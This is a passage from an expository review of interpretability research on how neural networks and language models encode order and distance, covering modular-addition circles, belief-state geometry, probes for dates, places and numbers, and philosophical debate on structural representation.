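Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who developed the theory behind this calculation, replied that it correctly predicts which networks form grids. Their reply is compatible with the criticism, because both sides' results imply that training a network to track position is not enough by itself to produce grids. It is still unknown whether the brain has anything like the required targets. The grid code is periodic, and it is metric only over short distances. Units whose activity repeats every 65 centimetres are in the same state at 0 and at 65 centimetres,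 so a network needs other units to tell the two places apart.

### Addition on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. With modulus 7, the numbers (called residues) run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 3 = 1. Networks trained on this task often place the residues on circles. A circle with frequency k puts residue a at the angle 2πka/7. At frequency 3, adding 1 to a residue moves it three sevenths of the way round, so the order round the circle is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2.

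Addition still works on this circle because the mapping is an isomorphism for modular addition. For example, 5 is one place round from 0 and 3 is two places round, so their sum is three places round, where 1 lies. However, distance on the circle does not reflect magnitude, since the neighbours of 0 are 5 and 2, while 1 is as far from 0 as any residue can be. The table gives straight-line distances for circles of radius 1, with the gap between residues counted the shorter way round the clock.

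| Gap between residues | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | All three circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 0.87 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.87 | 1.56 | 2.65 |

Nothing in the task favours frequency 1. If we multiply every residue by 3 modulo 7, the true statement 2 + 4 = 6 becomes 6 + 5 = 4, which is also true, and every other line of the addition table stays true as well. When the residues enter the network as arbitrary tokens, nothing in training distinguishes their usual order from this shuffled one. Ordinary addition leaves much less freedom to relabel. If a relabelling f of the counting numbers keeps every sum true, then f(2) = 2f(1), f(3) = 3f(1) and so on, so the labels stay evenly spaced.

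The last column of the table shows that measuring distances can miss structure. With all three circles at equal strength, every pair of residues is equally far apart, as in a one-hot code. The distances therefore show no structure, yet the network can still add by rotating each circle. It also adds more reliably with several circles than with one. Suppose each circle scores a candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the correct answer. On a single circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores 0.62. Summed over all three circles, the correct answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5.

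Gradient descent can find this solution without any hint of it in the inputs. *How Neural Networks Discover the Irreducible Grammar of Symmetry* (Yanjiang, 2026) summarises a preprint by Jianliang He and colleagues at Yale, who analysed networks trained to combine two elements of a finite group. A group is a set with an operation such as modular addition or the composition of rotations. They prove that, under idealised conditions, each hidden unit learns one of the basic patterns from which the group's structure can be rebuilt. For modular addition, these patterns are the waves, and units with different frequencies jointly determine the answer.

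The proof assumes units that square their input. Squaring is convenient because (cos x + cos y)² contains the term 2 cos x cos y, and products of this kind are used to compute the sum of two angles. Yanjiang notes that the proof does not show whether the result holds for the activation functions that most networks use.

### A map of what the network believes

The hidden structure can also be a set of probabilities. For example, a source might emit a, a, b over and over while an observer starts listening at a random point. The source has three states, one for each place in the cycle, and the observer's belief is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

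The observer starts in the middle, at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Hearing an *a* rules out one state and moves the belief to (0, ½, ½), halfway along an edge. A second *a* moves it to the corner where *b* comes next. After a *b*, the observer knows that the cycle has restarted. If an *a* follows, the observer knows that the cycle is one step further on. The next symbol is certain to be *a* in both cases, but the beliefs are at different corners. A network would merge these two beliefs if it kept only its prediction for the next symbol instead of the whole belief.

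In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues tested this idea on transformers that they trained to predict the output of random sources with hidden states. For one source with three states, the beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal in the triangle. A linear map from the transformer's activations reproduced this fractal, which became clearer during training. For another source, in which different beliefs can lead to the same prediction, the activations matched the beliefs when the researchers combined all the layers. The last layer alone was not enough, as one would expect if the network discards distinctions that no longer affect its output.

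The linear map is unlikely to have produced this result by itself, because it can't turn a structureless cloud of thousands of points into a particular fractal. It can still stretch and slant the triangle, so a good fit doesn't establish that distances match. But the map does preserve mixtures, so the activation for a belief halfway between two others should lie halfway between their activations in the directions that the map reads. This arrangement comes from how an observer should update its beliefs about the source, and isn't contained in the individual symbols or the next-symbol targets.

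## What probes and geometry find in language models

Nobody designs a language model's training text to contain a ranking or a clock, so researchers have no known structure to compare the model's activations with. They choose a variable, such as a song's release year, and measure which relations among its values the activations preserve. The evidence ranges from showing only that a probe can read the values to showing that distances along a curve in the activations match distances between the values.

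### Places and dates

In an early study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, the names of places and creative works. They saved the activation on the last token of each name at every layer, then fitted ridge regressions (linear probes with a penalty on large weights) to predict the latitude and longitude of the places and the dates of the works. The places came at three scales: the world, the United States and New York City. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), which extends the idea to 117 parts of the body, reports that Gurnee and Tegmark also compared these probes with nonlinear ones and concluded that the coordinates are linearly readable.

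A linear probe could read dates accurately from unordered labels, just as it could read the numbers 1 to 5 from one-hot codes. Suppose the activation for a song encodes only its decade, using one of seven unordered labels for the decades from 1950 to 2020. The probe can map each label to the midpoint of its decade. If the songs are spread evenly over the period, its R² is 0.98, because knowing which of k equal intervals a value falls in leaves only 1/k² of the variance unexplained. A probe for latitude could likewise do well from labels for states.

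Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this with a block holdout, which excludes a whole block of data from the probe's training rather than a single value. According to *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models*, the test showed that the linear features are directional. This is some evidence of order, but a probe that gets the direction right can still get the distance wrong.

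### Remainders and last digits

Researchers have studied numbers more closely, and their results seem to conflict. Some find waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, some a separate code for each decimal digit, and others a single compressed line.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token for Llama 3. They applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings in numerical order, which measures how strongly the sequence repeats at each period. They found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined that had learned from ordinary text, from classical word embeddings to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

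A network can therefore have a peak at period 10 without separating the numbers that end in 7 from the rest. Fu and colleagues illustrate this by placing each number on a line at 5 × (its last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit), so 47 is at 35 + 4B. If B is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and those ending in 8 between 40 and 43, so a linear classifier can identify the last digit. If B is 31, the numbers 50, 47 and 48 lie at 155, 159 and 164. Last digits are then so mixed along the line that a linear classifier does little better than guessing, yet the peak at period 10 is the same in both cases.

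This also happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, then used linear classifiers to predict whether a number was odd or even and what its last digit was. They tested the classifiers on held-out numbers, with scores from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). A transformer scored 96 for odd and even and 85 for the last digit (about 87 per cent accuracy). Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had stronger waves than the transformer but scored no better than chance. Its scores rose to 85 and 39 after the researchers added connections that let each layer's input bypass the layer.

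The training text also matters. When Fu and colleagues replaced each number in the text with a random draw that kept the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the last digit could no longer be read. Moving real sequences of numbers into unrelated passages cut the transformer's score for the last digit from 85 to 29. A transformer limited to two tokens at a time still scored 41.

Training on addition alone can produce the same structure if the task requires it. Nine-digit numbers are split into three-digit tokens, so the network must compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000. In networks trained on these sums, the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfectly readable. When every number fitted into one token, the network did not need to compute a sum modulo 1,000, and accuracy in reading the remainders stayed near chance. Training on six-digit sums in base 15 instead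 made the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 readable. This supports the view that networks keep the distinctions that help them meet their training objective.

Fu and colleagues also tested released models. The table gives scores for the remainders after division by five different numbers.

| Model | Parameters | 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99 | −4 | −9 | −7 | 100 |
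| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 100 | 100 | −10 | 11 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100 | 99 | 84 | 92 | 100 |

Larger or newer models separate more kinds of remainder, including some that decimal notation doesn't display. These scores show that the remainders are distinct, but not that they are ordered, since a classifier can separate ten last digits whether or not 7 lies between 6 and 8. The Fourier peaks could provide evidence of order. Ten unordered labels for the last digit would give equally strong waves at periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, so a much stronger wave at period 10 than at 3.33 would be evidence that the digits lie in order around a loop.

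*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports that different families of language models develop equivalent and broadly interchangeable wave-like embeddings. This is stronger evidence of a shared code than having the same peaks, because even the raw frequencies have those peaks.

### A code for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80 per cent of its wrong answers had a single incorrect digit, often not the last one. If the right answer was 833, the model was more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. A model that added noisy magnitudes would be more likely to produce the numbers closest to the right answer.

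Levy and Geva then trained a circular probe for each digit, a linear map from the activation to a point on a circle, with digit d at 36 × d degrees. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit of a number right 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, but Llama 3 8B has a single token for each number up to 999, so its tokenization doesn't require it to represent digits separately. Probes for other bases typically scored no more than 20 per cent, although base 5 did somewhat better. The Llama 3 8B probes, though trained only on numerals, also worked on numbers written as words from "zero" to "fifty", with 69 per cent accuracy at the best layer.

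A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on one circle recovered the exact number less than 1 per cent of the time. Levy and Geva take this as evidence against a single code for magnitude, but the test requires the probe to separate neighbouring numbers only 0.18 degrees apart. An activation could encode magnitude to within 1 per cent and still fail almost every time.

The probe's success in base 10 doesn't show that the model arranges digits in a circle, since the probe's weights could place ten unordered labels on one. Levy and Geva's intervention has the same limitation. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed the part of the activation that lay along one digit's two probe directions. On a circle, this moves the digit by five places, so 375 should become 325. The model produced the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and a number close to it in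 about half. A similar edit based on a linear number line produced the intended number less than 1 per cent of the time.

To get these results, Levy and Geva had to make the reversed part 19 times as large as the original. An edit of that size would also work on unordered labels. Suppose a tens digit of 7 has a one-hot code, with 1 in the entry for 7 and 0 in the others. The edit changes the entry for 7 to −3 and raises the entry for 2 to 4 and those for 1 and 3 to 3.2. The model would then tend to output 2, with 1 and 3 as the most likely mistakes. The intervention therefore shows that separate digit codes affect the output, but not that the digits lie in order.

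The evidence for order comes from a PCA plot of layer 2, made without digit labels. The numbers from 0 to 99 increase clockwise along one half circle, and the rest increase along another. As with the votes in Congress, an arch like this appears when similarity falls with distance, so the plot is better evidence for order than for a closed loop.

### Directions that rise with a quantity

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked models for numeric facts such as a person's year of birth. They used partial least squares, which finds directions along which activations vary together with a target, to identify a few directions that predicted the answer. When they moved activations along one of these directions, the model's answers changed correspondingly. They found these monotonic codes, which only rise or only fall with the quantity,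 in every model they examined.

This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, provided the answers pass through the values in between. With one-hot codes for 1 to 5, the direction that predicts the value is (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2). Moving the code for 3 along this direction raises the entry for 5 twice as fast as the entry for 4, so the largest entry jumps from 3 straight to 5. It would be much harder to get answers that move steadily through 4 from unordered labels.

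Heinzerling and Inui also found that their edits had large side effects on other numeric properties. They suggest that some of the directions encode generic ranges of numbers rather than a specific property such as year of birth.

### Depth, indentation and tables

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar compared several ordered variables in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. The variables were the nesting depth of mixed brackets (up to 10), indentation in Python code, rows and columns in synthetic tables, and the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. For each variable, they averaged the activations for each value and counted how many PCA axes were needed to capture 90 per cent of the variance between the averages.

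| Variable | Values | Best probe score on new data | Axes for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 98–100% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar concluded that a model forms a clean one-dimensional code for a variable when it can compute that variable from the token itself. Variables that combine information from several positions need more dimensions, and order of magnitude, which depends on meaning, has no coherent curve. They call this scheme tentative because it rests on four tasks.

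The number of axes, however, is a poor test of order. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while depth 0 stands apart. Suppose the ten nonzero depths were all equally far from one another, in no order, and depth 0 were seven times that distance from their centre. The first axis would then hold 91 per cent of the variance, but it would only separate "no brackets" from "some brackets".

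A code can also be ordered without fitting on one axis. In the earlier arch example, where the similarity between five values halves with each step, the first axis accounts for only 44 per cent of the variance, and four axes are needed to reach 90 per cent. Bassi and Tomar's figures for indentation (47 to 54 per cent on the first axis) are therefore compatible with a perfectly ordered curve.

Better evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Among the 20 features that varied most with bracket depth, four or five rose or fell steadily with it at the best layer of each Gemma model. Other features responded mainly to one depth, as number neurons in monkeys respond mainly to one number. For order of magnitude, none of the top 20 features was monotonic at any layer, and the averages showed no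 clear progression in the PCA plots. This is evidence that the order is missing or hard to find, at least for numbers scattered through web text.

Bassi and Tomar's explanation, local computation, seems doubtful for brackets because the depth of a closing bracket depends on all the brackets before it. The probes were right on over 99 per cent of their training examples but only 53 to 57 per cent of new ones. Bassi and Tomar suspect that the probes relied on accidental links between particular brackets and particular depths. If so, the single axis may partly reflect which bracket the model is reading.

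Differences between models also complicate the explanation. In the middle layers of Qwen3 4B, one axis held nearly all the variance for indentation and table rows, compared with 45 to 65 per cent in the Gemma models. Attention heads in Qwen3 4B also rearranged the distances between values much more than those in the Gemma models. Bassi and Tomar measured this by comparing the distances before and after a head computes its queries. The heads that rearranged indentation most kept the levels roughly in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77. For orders of magnitude, the corresponding correlations were at most 0.23.

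Bassi and Tomar checked that the main axes contain the variable by replacing a token's coordinates on the top three axes with those of a token that had a different value. In Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the indentation probe's accuracy from 93 per cent to 43 per cent, while the same swap along three random directions made almost no difference. The swap tests whether the probe depends on these directions, but it does not test for order, because unordered labels would pass too. Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the swap changes the text the model writes, and they leave larger models to future work.

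### A compressed number line

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tested both the order and the spacing of numbers in language models. They wanted to know whether models place numbers on a logarithmic line, with more room for small numbers, as people are often said to do. They showed each model three examples of a number followed by an equals sign and the same number again, then a new number and an equals sign. They recorded the activation on the last equals sign and kept only the cases where the model then repeated the new number correctly.

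AlQuabeh and colleagues used numbers in groups: 1 to 20, then about 40 numbers around 100, 40 around 1,000 and so on. For each model, they analyzed the layer where the first PCA axis held the most variance. They measured order by the rank correlation between the numbers and their positions on that axis. For spacing, they estimated the factor by which the steps between group averages grow from one to the next. A factor of 1 means that every tenfold increase takes up the same length, as on a logarithmic scale, and a factor of 10 would mean that the numbers are evenly spaced. As a control, they used strings of random letters about as long as the numbers.

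| Model | Layer | Order, numbers | Order, letters | Spacing factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 8 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 |

All the spacing factors are far below 10. In Pythia 2.8B, each step is about half as long as the one before, which is even more compressed than logarithmic spacing. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that doesn't preserve order, so its spacing factor doesn't mean much.

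The groups are so far apart that the rank correlations would be high even if the models didn't order the numbers within each group. A code that recorded only which of k groups a number belonged to, and scrambled the numbers within each group, would still have a correlation of about 1 − 1/k², or 0.96 for five groups. So the scores show that the models order numbers by approximate size, but not that they place 1,003 before 1,004. In Mistral 7B and Pythia 2.8B, letter strings were almost as well ordered as numbers, which suggests that length explains much of the ordering. Length explains much less of it in Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 Large.

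The measured spacing also depends on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used partial least squares with the numbers as targets, the factor for Mistral 7B rose from about 1 to about 15, with a large margin of error. That method favours directions that spread the largest numbers apart. PCA doesn't use the numbers, so the spacing it finds is better evidence about the activations.

The order was less consistent for facts about the world. AlQuabeh and colleagues asked two models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of places, and applied partial least squares to the activations at the question mark. The rank correlation for birth years was 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.03 in Llama 3.2 1B. For populations it was about 0.63 in both models, which the researchers considered too weak to estimate spacing reliably.

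Another 2025 study, by Fangwei Zhu and colleagues, found that linear probes predicted the plain values of numbers better than their logarithms, and concluded that language models encode numbers linearly. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that both findings can be right, since a logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short range. From 40 to 50, a straight line accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the logarithm. Even from 1 to 1,000 it accounts for about 75 per cent, so a linear probe can score well on a logarithmic code.

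The same paper describes a test for waves, to be run only if smooth curves explained less than 20 per cent of the variance. They always explained more than 68 per cent, so the test was not run. Smooth curves may well be the main structure in those models, but waves could account for some of the remaining variance, which was as much as a third of the total.

### How one activation can encode 47 in several ways

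An activation has thousands of dimensions, so it can contain a compressed number line, a code for each digit and waves at the same time, each in its own directions. Levy and Geva say that models may have several redundant codes for numbers.

On a logarithmic line, the number 47 lies at 3.85, its natural logarithm. If each digit has its own circle, the tens digit, 4, lies at 144 degrees and the last digit, 7, lies at 252 degrees. A further direction has the value 1 for odd numbers, such as 47, and −1 for even ones. The last digit is the remainder after division by 10, so its circle is also a wave of period 10, and the odd–even direction is a wave of period 2. Two of the rival findings, digit circles and periodic waves, therefore partly describe the same structure.

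The table gives the distance from 47 to five other numbers in each part of this code. Both circles have a radius of 1, and all the parts are at right angles to one another.

| From 47 to | Logarithmic line | Tens circle | Last-digit circle | Odd or even | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 2.00 | 2.09 |
| 49 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| 52 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.90 |
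| 57 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 97 | 0.72 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.13 |

The numbers are in order along the line but not by total distance, since the closest number to 47 is 57, and 48 is almost as far from 47 as 97 is. Real models may have something similar. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* cites evidence that their number codes mix numerical distance with how many digits two numbers share. A later layer can still compare sizes, because a weighted sum can pick out the line and ignore everything else.

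The choice of numbers affects whether the logarithmic line or the digit circles stand out. For numbers sampled evenly from 1 to 1,000, the variance along the line is about 1. For five groups around 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, it is about 10.6, while no axis of a digit circle can have a variance above 1, so PCA will then find the line first. AlQuabeh and colleagues sampled roughly in such groups, whereas Levy and Geva used every number up to 2,000, with a separate probe for each digit.

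In Mistral 7B, one study found a compressed number line and another found readable digits, from the third layer in each case. The two studies used different prompts and measured different tokens, so nobody has yet found both codes in the same activation.

### Loops and curves

Joshua Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to isolate the parts of activations that represent weekdays and months. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the weekdays and the months each formed a circle when plotted on two axes. Karkada and colleagues' theory explains how text statistics can produce such loops. Modell and colleagues plotted the same data on three axes and found that the loops also bend up and down along the third, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out part of the distance between the days.

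Modell and colleagues then tested order and distance separately. For the years 1900 to 1999, they used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, isolated in the same way. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, without using the years, and measured the shortest path through these links from the average activation for 1900. Path length ordered the years almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

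The curve, however, gives more length to recent years, so distances along it don't match the number of years. When Modell and colleagues measured time by the logarithm of 2019 − year (GPT-2 came out in 2019), the differences between years correlated at 0.99 with path lengths. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A logarithmic number line would make later steps very slightly shorter, so the model doesn't seem to represent years as ordinary numbers.

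Modell and colleagues chose this scale after the plain one had failed, so it needs testing on other models. The high correlation is weak evidence by itself, because positions on this stretched scale correlate at 0.98 with the plain years, despite the sixfold difference between steps. Their plot of path lengths is more convincing evidence, because the recent years are visibly further apart.

For dates and colours, they used an OpenAI model that turns a piece of text into 3,072 numbers. The dates from "1st January" to "31st December" formed a loop, and path lengths along it correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates, counted the shorter way round the year. This is the best example of metric structure among these studies, but it holds only along the loop, because the cosine similarity of distant dates didn't follow the calendar.

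The colour names came from a large online survey. Modell and colleagues removed greyish and very bright colours, along with names that didn't obviously refer to a colour, such as fruits and gemstones. The rest lay in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red, but there was only weak evidence that the distances between them matched those on the wheel. For both dates and colours, the PCA axes that the researchers left out often had clear structure too, and the researchers suspect that the model's own notion of similarity is richer than a calendar or a colour wheel. Links between nearest neighbours can cut across a curve and make some paths far too short, and someone often has to remove these links by hand.

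*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalyzes Gurnee and Tegmark's data with a method that doesn't assume a straight line. The data contain 29,503 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. An ordinary probe predicts the date itself. The paper's Manifold Probe looks for several functions of the date that weighted sums of the activation can predict, and builds them from flexible curves with about four joints per year. If the activations lay along a straight line, one such function would be enough. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the method fitted at least five, which together trace a curve, and checked them on the half of the works not used for fitting. So the direction that a linear probe finds for dates probably captures one dimension of a curve that extends into others.

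| Variable | Structure found | Structure tested and not found |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Readable coordinates, with some order across regions left out of training | None |
| Release dates | Readable dates that lie along a curve | None |
| Remainders for 2, 5 and 10 | Distinct classes in transformers and newer recurrent networks | Distinct classes in a standard LSTM |
| Decimal digits | A separate code for each digit | The exact value on a single circle |
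| Size of a number, in short prompts | Rough order and strongly compressed spacing in five of six models | Even spacing |
| Size of a number, in web text | Partly readable orders of magnitude | Clear order among the averages |
| Birth years | Order along a direction in several models | Order in Llama 3.2 1B |
| Populations | Weak order | A reliable estimate of spacing |
| Bracket depth | One main axis, with some features that follow depth | Accurate readings on new text |
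| Table columns | One main axis and accurate readings | None |
| Indentation and table rows | Accurate or fairly accurate readings, with rough order of indentation in some attention heads | A single axis in the Gemma models |
| Weekdays and months | Closed loops | Flat circles |
| Years 1900–1999 | Order along a curve, with more length for recent years | Equal distance per year |
| Dates in the year | A loop with distances that match along the curve | Matching similarity between distant dates |
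| Colours | A loop in the order of the colour wheel | Strong evidence of matching distances |

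## Whether networks use the order they encode

A language model could arrange its activations for the weekdays in a circle while its later layers use each day's activation only as a label. In his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea argued that a match between internal states and the world counts as representation only if the system exploits the match and this helps explain why the system succeeds at a task.

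Place cells in the rat's hippocampus illustrate how a brain could use a match between the links among its cells and the relations among the places they represent. Cells for adjacent places tend to activate one another, and Shea describes how a resting animal's brain could plan a route by comparing chains of cells that lead from the start to the goal. Choosing a chain of four cells over a chain of seven gives the shorter route only because cells that activate one another represent neighbouring places. If the links between cells were random, choosing the shorter chain would work no better than guessing.

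### What it takes to exploit a match

The philosopher Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, splits Shea's criterion into two requirements. Later processing must be causally sensitive to the relation among the internal states, and success must depend on how closely that relation matches one in the world. Slight differences in neurons' colour might happen to match the order of something outside the brain, but they would fail the first requirement because nothing in the brain responds to hue. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might affect its behaviour and happen to match the distances between some asteroids, but this match would fail the second requirement because the asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies.

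Showing that a network responds to a state is easier than showing that it responds to a relation between states. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge whatever the topic. This shows that the feature affects the output, but a purely nominal state, which has no ordered relation to other states, would also affect it.

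For relations, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found a vector that changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added it while the model was processing other countries, it often turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams tentatively suggests that the model may compute the offset from one country to its capital and apply it to another. But the vector might also cause later layers to look up each country's capital separately. Even if Williams is right, the model would be using a repeated offset, which doesn't require the countries to be in any order.

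The other requirement, that success depend on the match, is harder to apply to a model that only reads and writes text. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages well enough to reply, but has no contact with the coconuts the islanders write about. Language models may be in the same position. Suppose a model's activations for cities match a map. The way people write about cities also roughly matches the map, so the model's success may depend only on how well its activations match the text.

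What counts as success depends on the task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland but correctly predicts what people write. Following Shea, Williams uses the model's training to decide which standard applies. Pretraining rewards probable text, whereas later training on human ratings can reward true answers because they are true. Even a model that has only been pretrained might represent the facts as a step towards predicting text.

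Williams proposes testing this by adjusting the activations to fit either the real-world structure or the statistics of the text more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. The test needs cases where the two differ. Australia may be one, because writers probably mention it with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra.

A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues comes close to doing half of this test. They moved two models' activations along directions that a probe had linked to latitude and longitude. Moving the activations away from a city's correct coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, and moving them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues did not test the rival match with text, and that they scored the answers against geography although the models had learned only to predict text. The result is also weak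 evidence about order, because pushing an activation away from its usual position would damage an unordered code too.

The dispute over whether a model's states represent years or only the ways people write about years matters less to the question of order than to the question of meaning. A model that subtracts one year from another uses their order and spacing either way.

In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga doubts that "structural representation" picks out a special class of mechanisms, because on a loose definition even an on–off detector is one. Some crickets, for example, have cells that detect the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose one of these cells fires 50 times faster when ultrasound is present, and the ultrasound's frequency is 20,000 times that of ordinary background noise. The relation "50 times faster" between the cell's firing rates then maps to the relation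 "20,000 times higher" between the sound frequencies, and this match helps explain how the cricket escapes.

A stricter definition, close to Shea's, requires the system to use the relation between the states, as we use distances on a map. The cricket doesn't meet this definition, because nothing compares "on" with "off". But Artiga also warns that if theorists keep adding conditions, such as sensitivity to relations, a rich structure or use when the represented thing is absent, those conditions may provide the explanation, and the mechanisms that meet them may not form a unified kind. For networks, we can accept this and still ask which relation a particular computation uses. The counting network that looks up a separate response for each of five evenly spaced states uses the match in the loose sense, but it doesn't use the spacing.

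### Counting towards the end of a line

Emails, court rulings and computer code often have lines of limited width, so a language model that predicts them must also predict where the lines end. Its input is a series of tokens, without their lengths in characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this task. In the paper's main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Adding it would bring the line to 52 characters, so the model should start a new line.

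A linear probe predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six PCA axes together capture 95 per cent of the variance in these averages. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features that respond to overlapping stretches of the curve. The stretches get wider as the count rises, much as the responses of number neurons do.

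To determine how much room is left on a line, attention heads compare the character count with the line width, which the model stores at the tokens for earlier line breaks. Their learned matrices rotate the curve for counts so that each count lines up with a width a few characters larger. The heads then attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

Suppose the counts and widths lie on a circle, with 20 degrees per character, and one head turns the count forward by two characters, or 40 degrees, before comparing it with the width. Its score is the cosine of 20° × (characters left − 2), whatever the width. Another head turns the count by six characters. The last two columns show the result if the counts and widths instead lie on a straight line and a head multiplies them.

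| Characters left | Circle, turned by 2 | Circle, turned by 6 | Line, width 10 | Line, width 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | −0.50 | 100 | 196 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 80 | 168 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 60 | 140 |
| 8 | −0.50 | 0.77 | 20 | 84 |

On the line, the score is higher with eight characters left at width 14 than with two left at width 10, so no single threshold works for both widths. On the circle, a given number of characters left gets the same score at every width. One head's score still doesn't distinguish zero characters left from four, but the other head's score does. Similarly, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds almost identically to 5 and 17 characters left, but the combined output of several heads separates them.

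Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional code could not support this comparison, which seems slightly too strong. If each activation also contains a fixed entry of 1, a head can take the dot product of (count, 1) and (1, −width), which gives the count minus the width. Their other argument for a curve is better. If counts were equally spaced along a straight line from zero, the activation for 150 would be 150 times as long as the activation for 1, and the transformer's normalisation steps would squeeze the large counts together. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without such long activations.

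The comparison is good evidence that the model uses order and spacing. With one-hot codes for 150 counts and 150 widths, a head would need to store 22,500 scores. If counts and widths each occupy six dimensions, the head has only 36 numbers to adjust. Those 36 numbers can produce the same shift along the whole range only if the counts are laid out regularly. If the counts were shuffled along the curve, one rotation would almost never pair them all with the right widths.

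Gurnee and colleagues then removed the six-dimensional count code from an early layer, which hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the word would fit if the count were 40 or less. They replaced the code for 42 with the average code for other counts, in three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens, and this changed whether the model broke the line. These interventions show that the model uses the count, but swapping unordered labels would have had the same effect, so the evidence for order still comes from the rotation.

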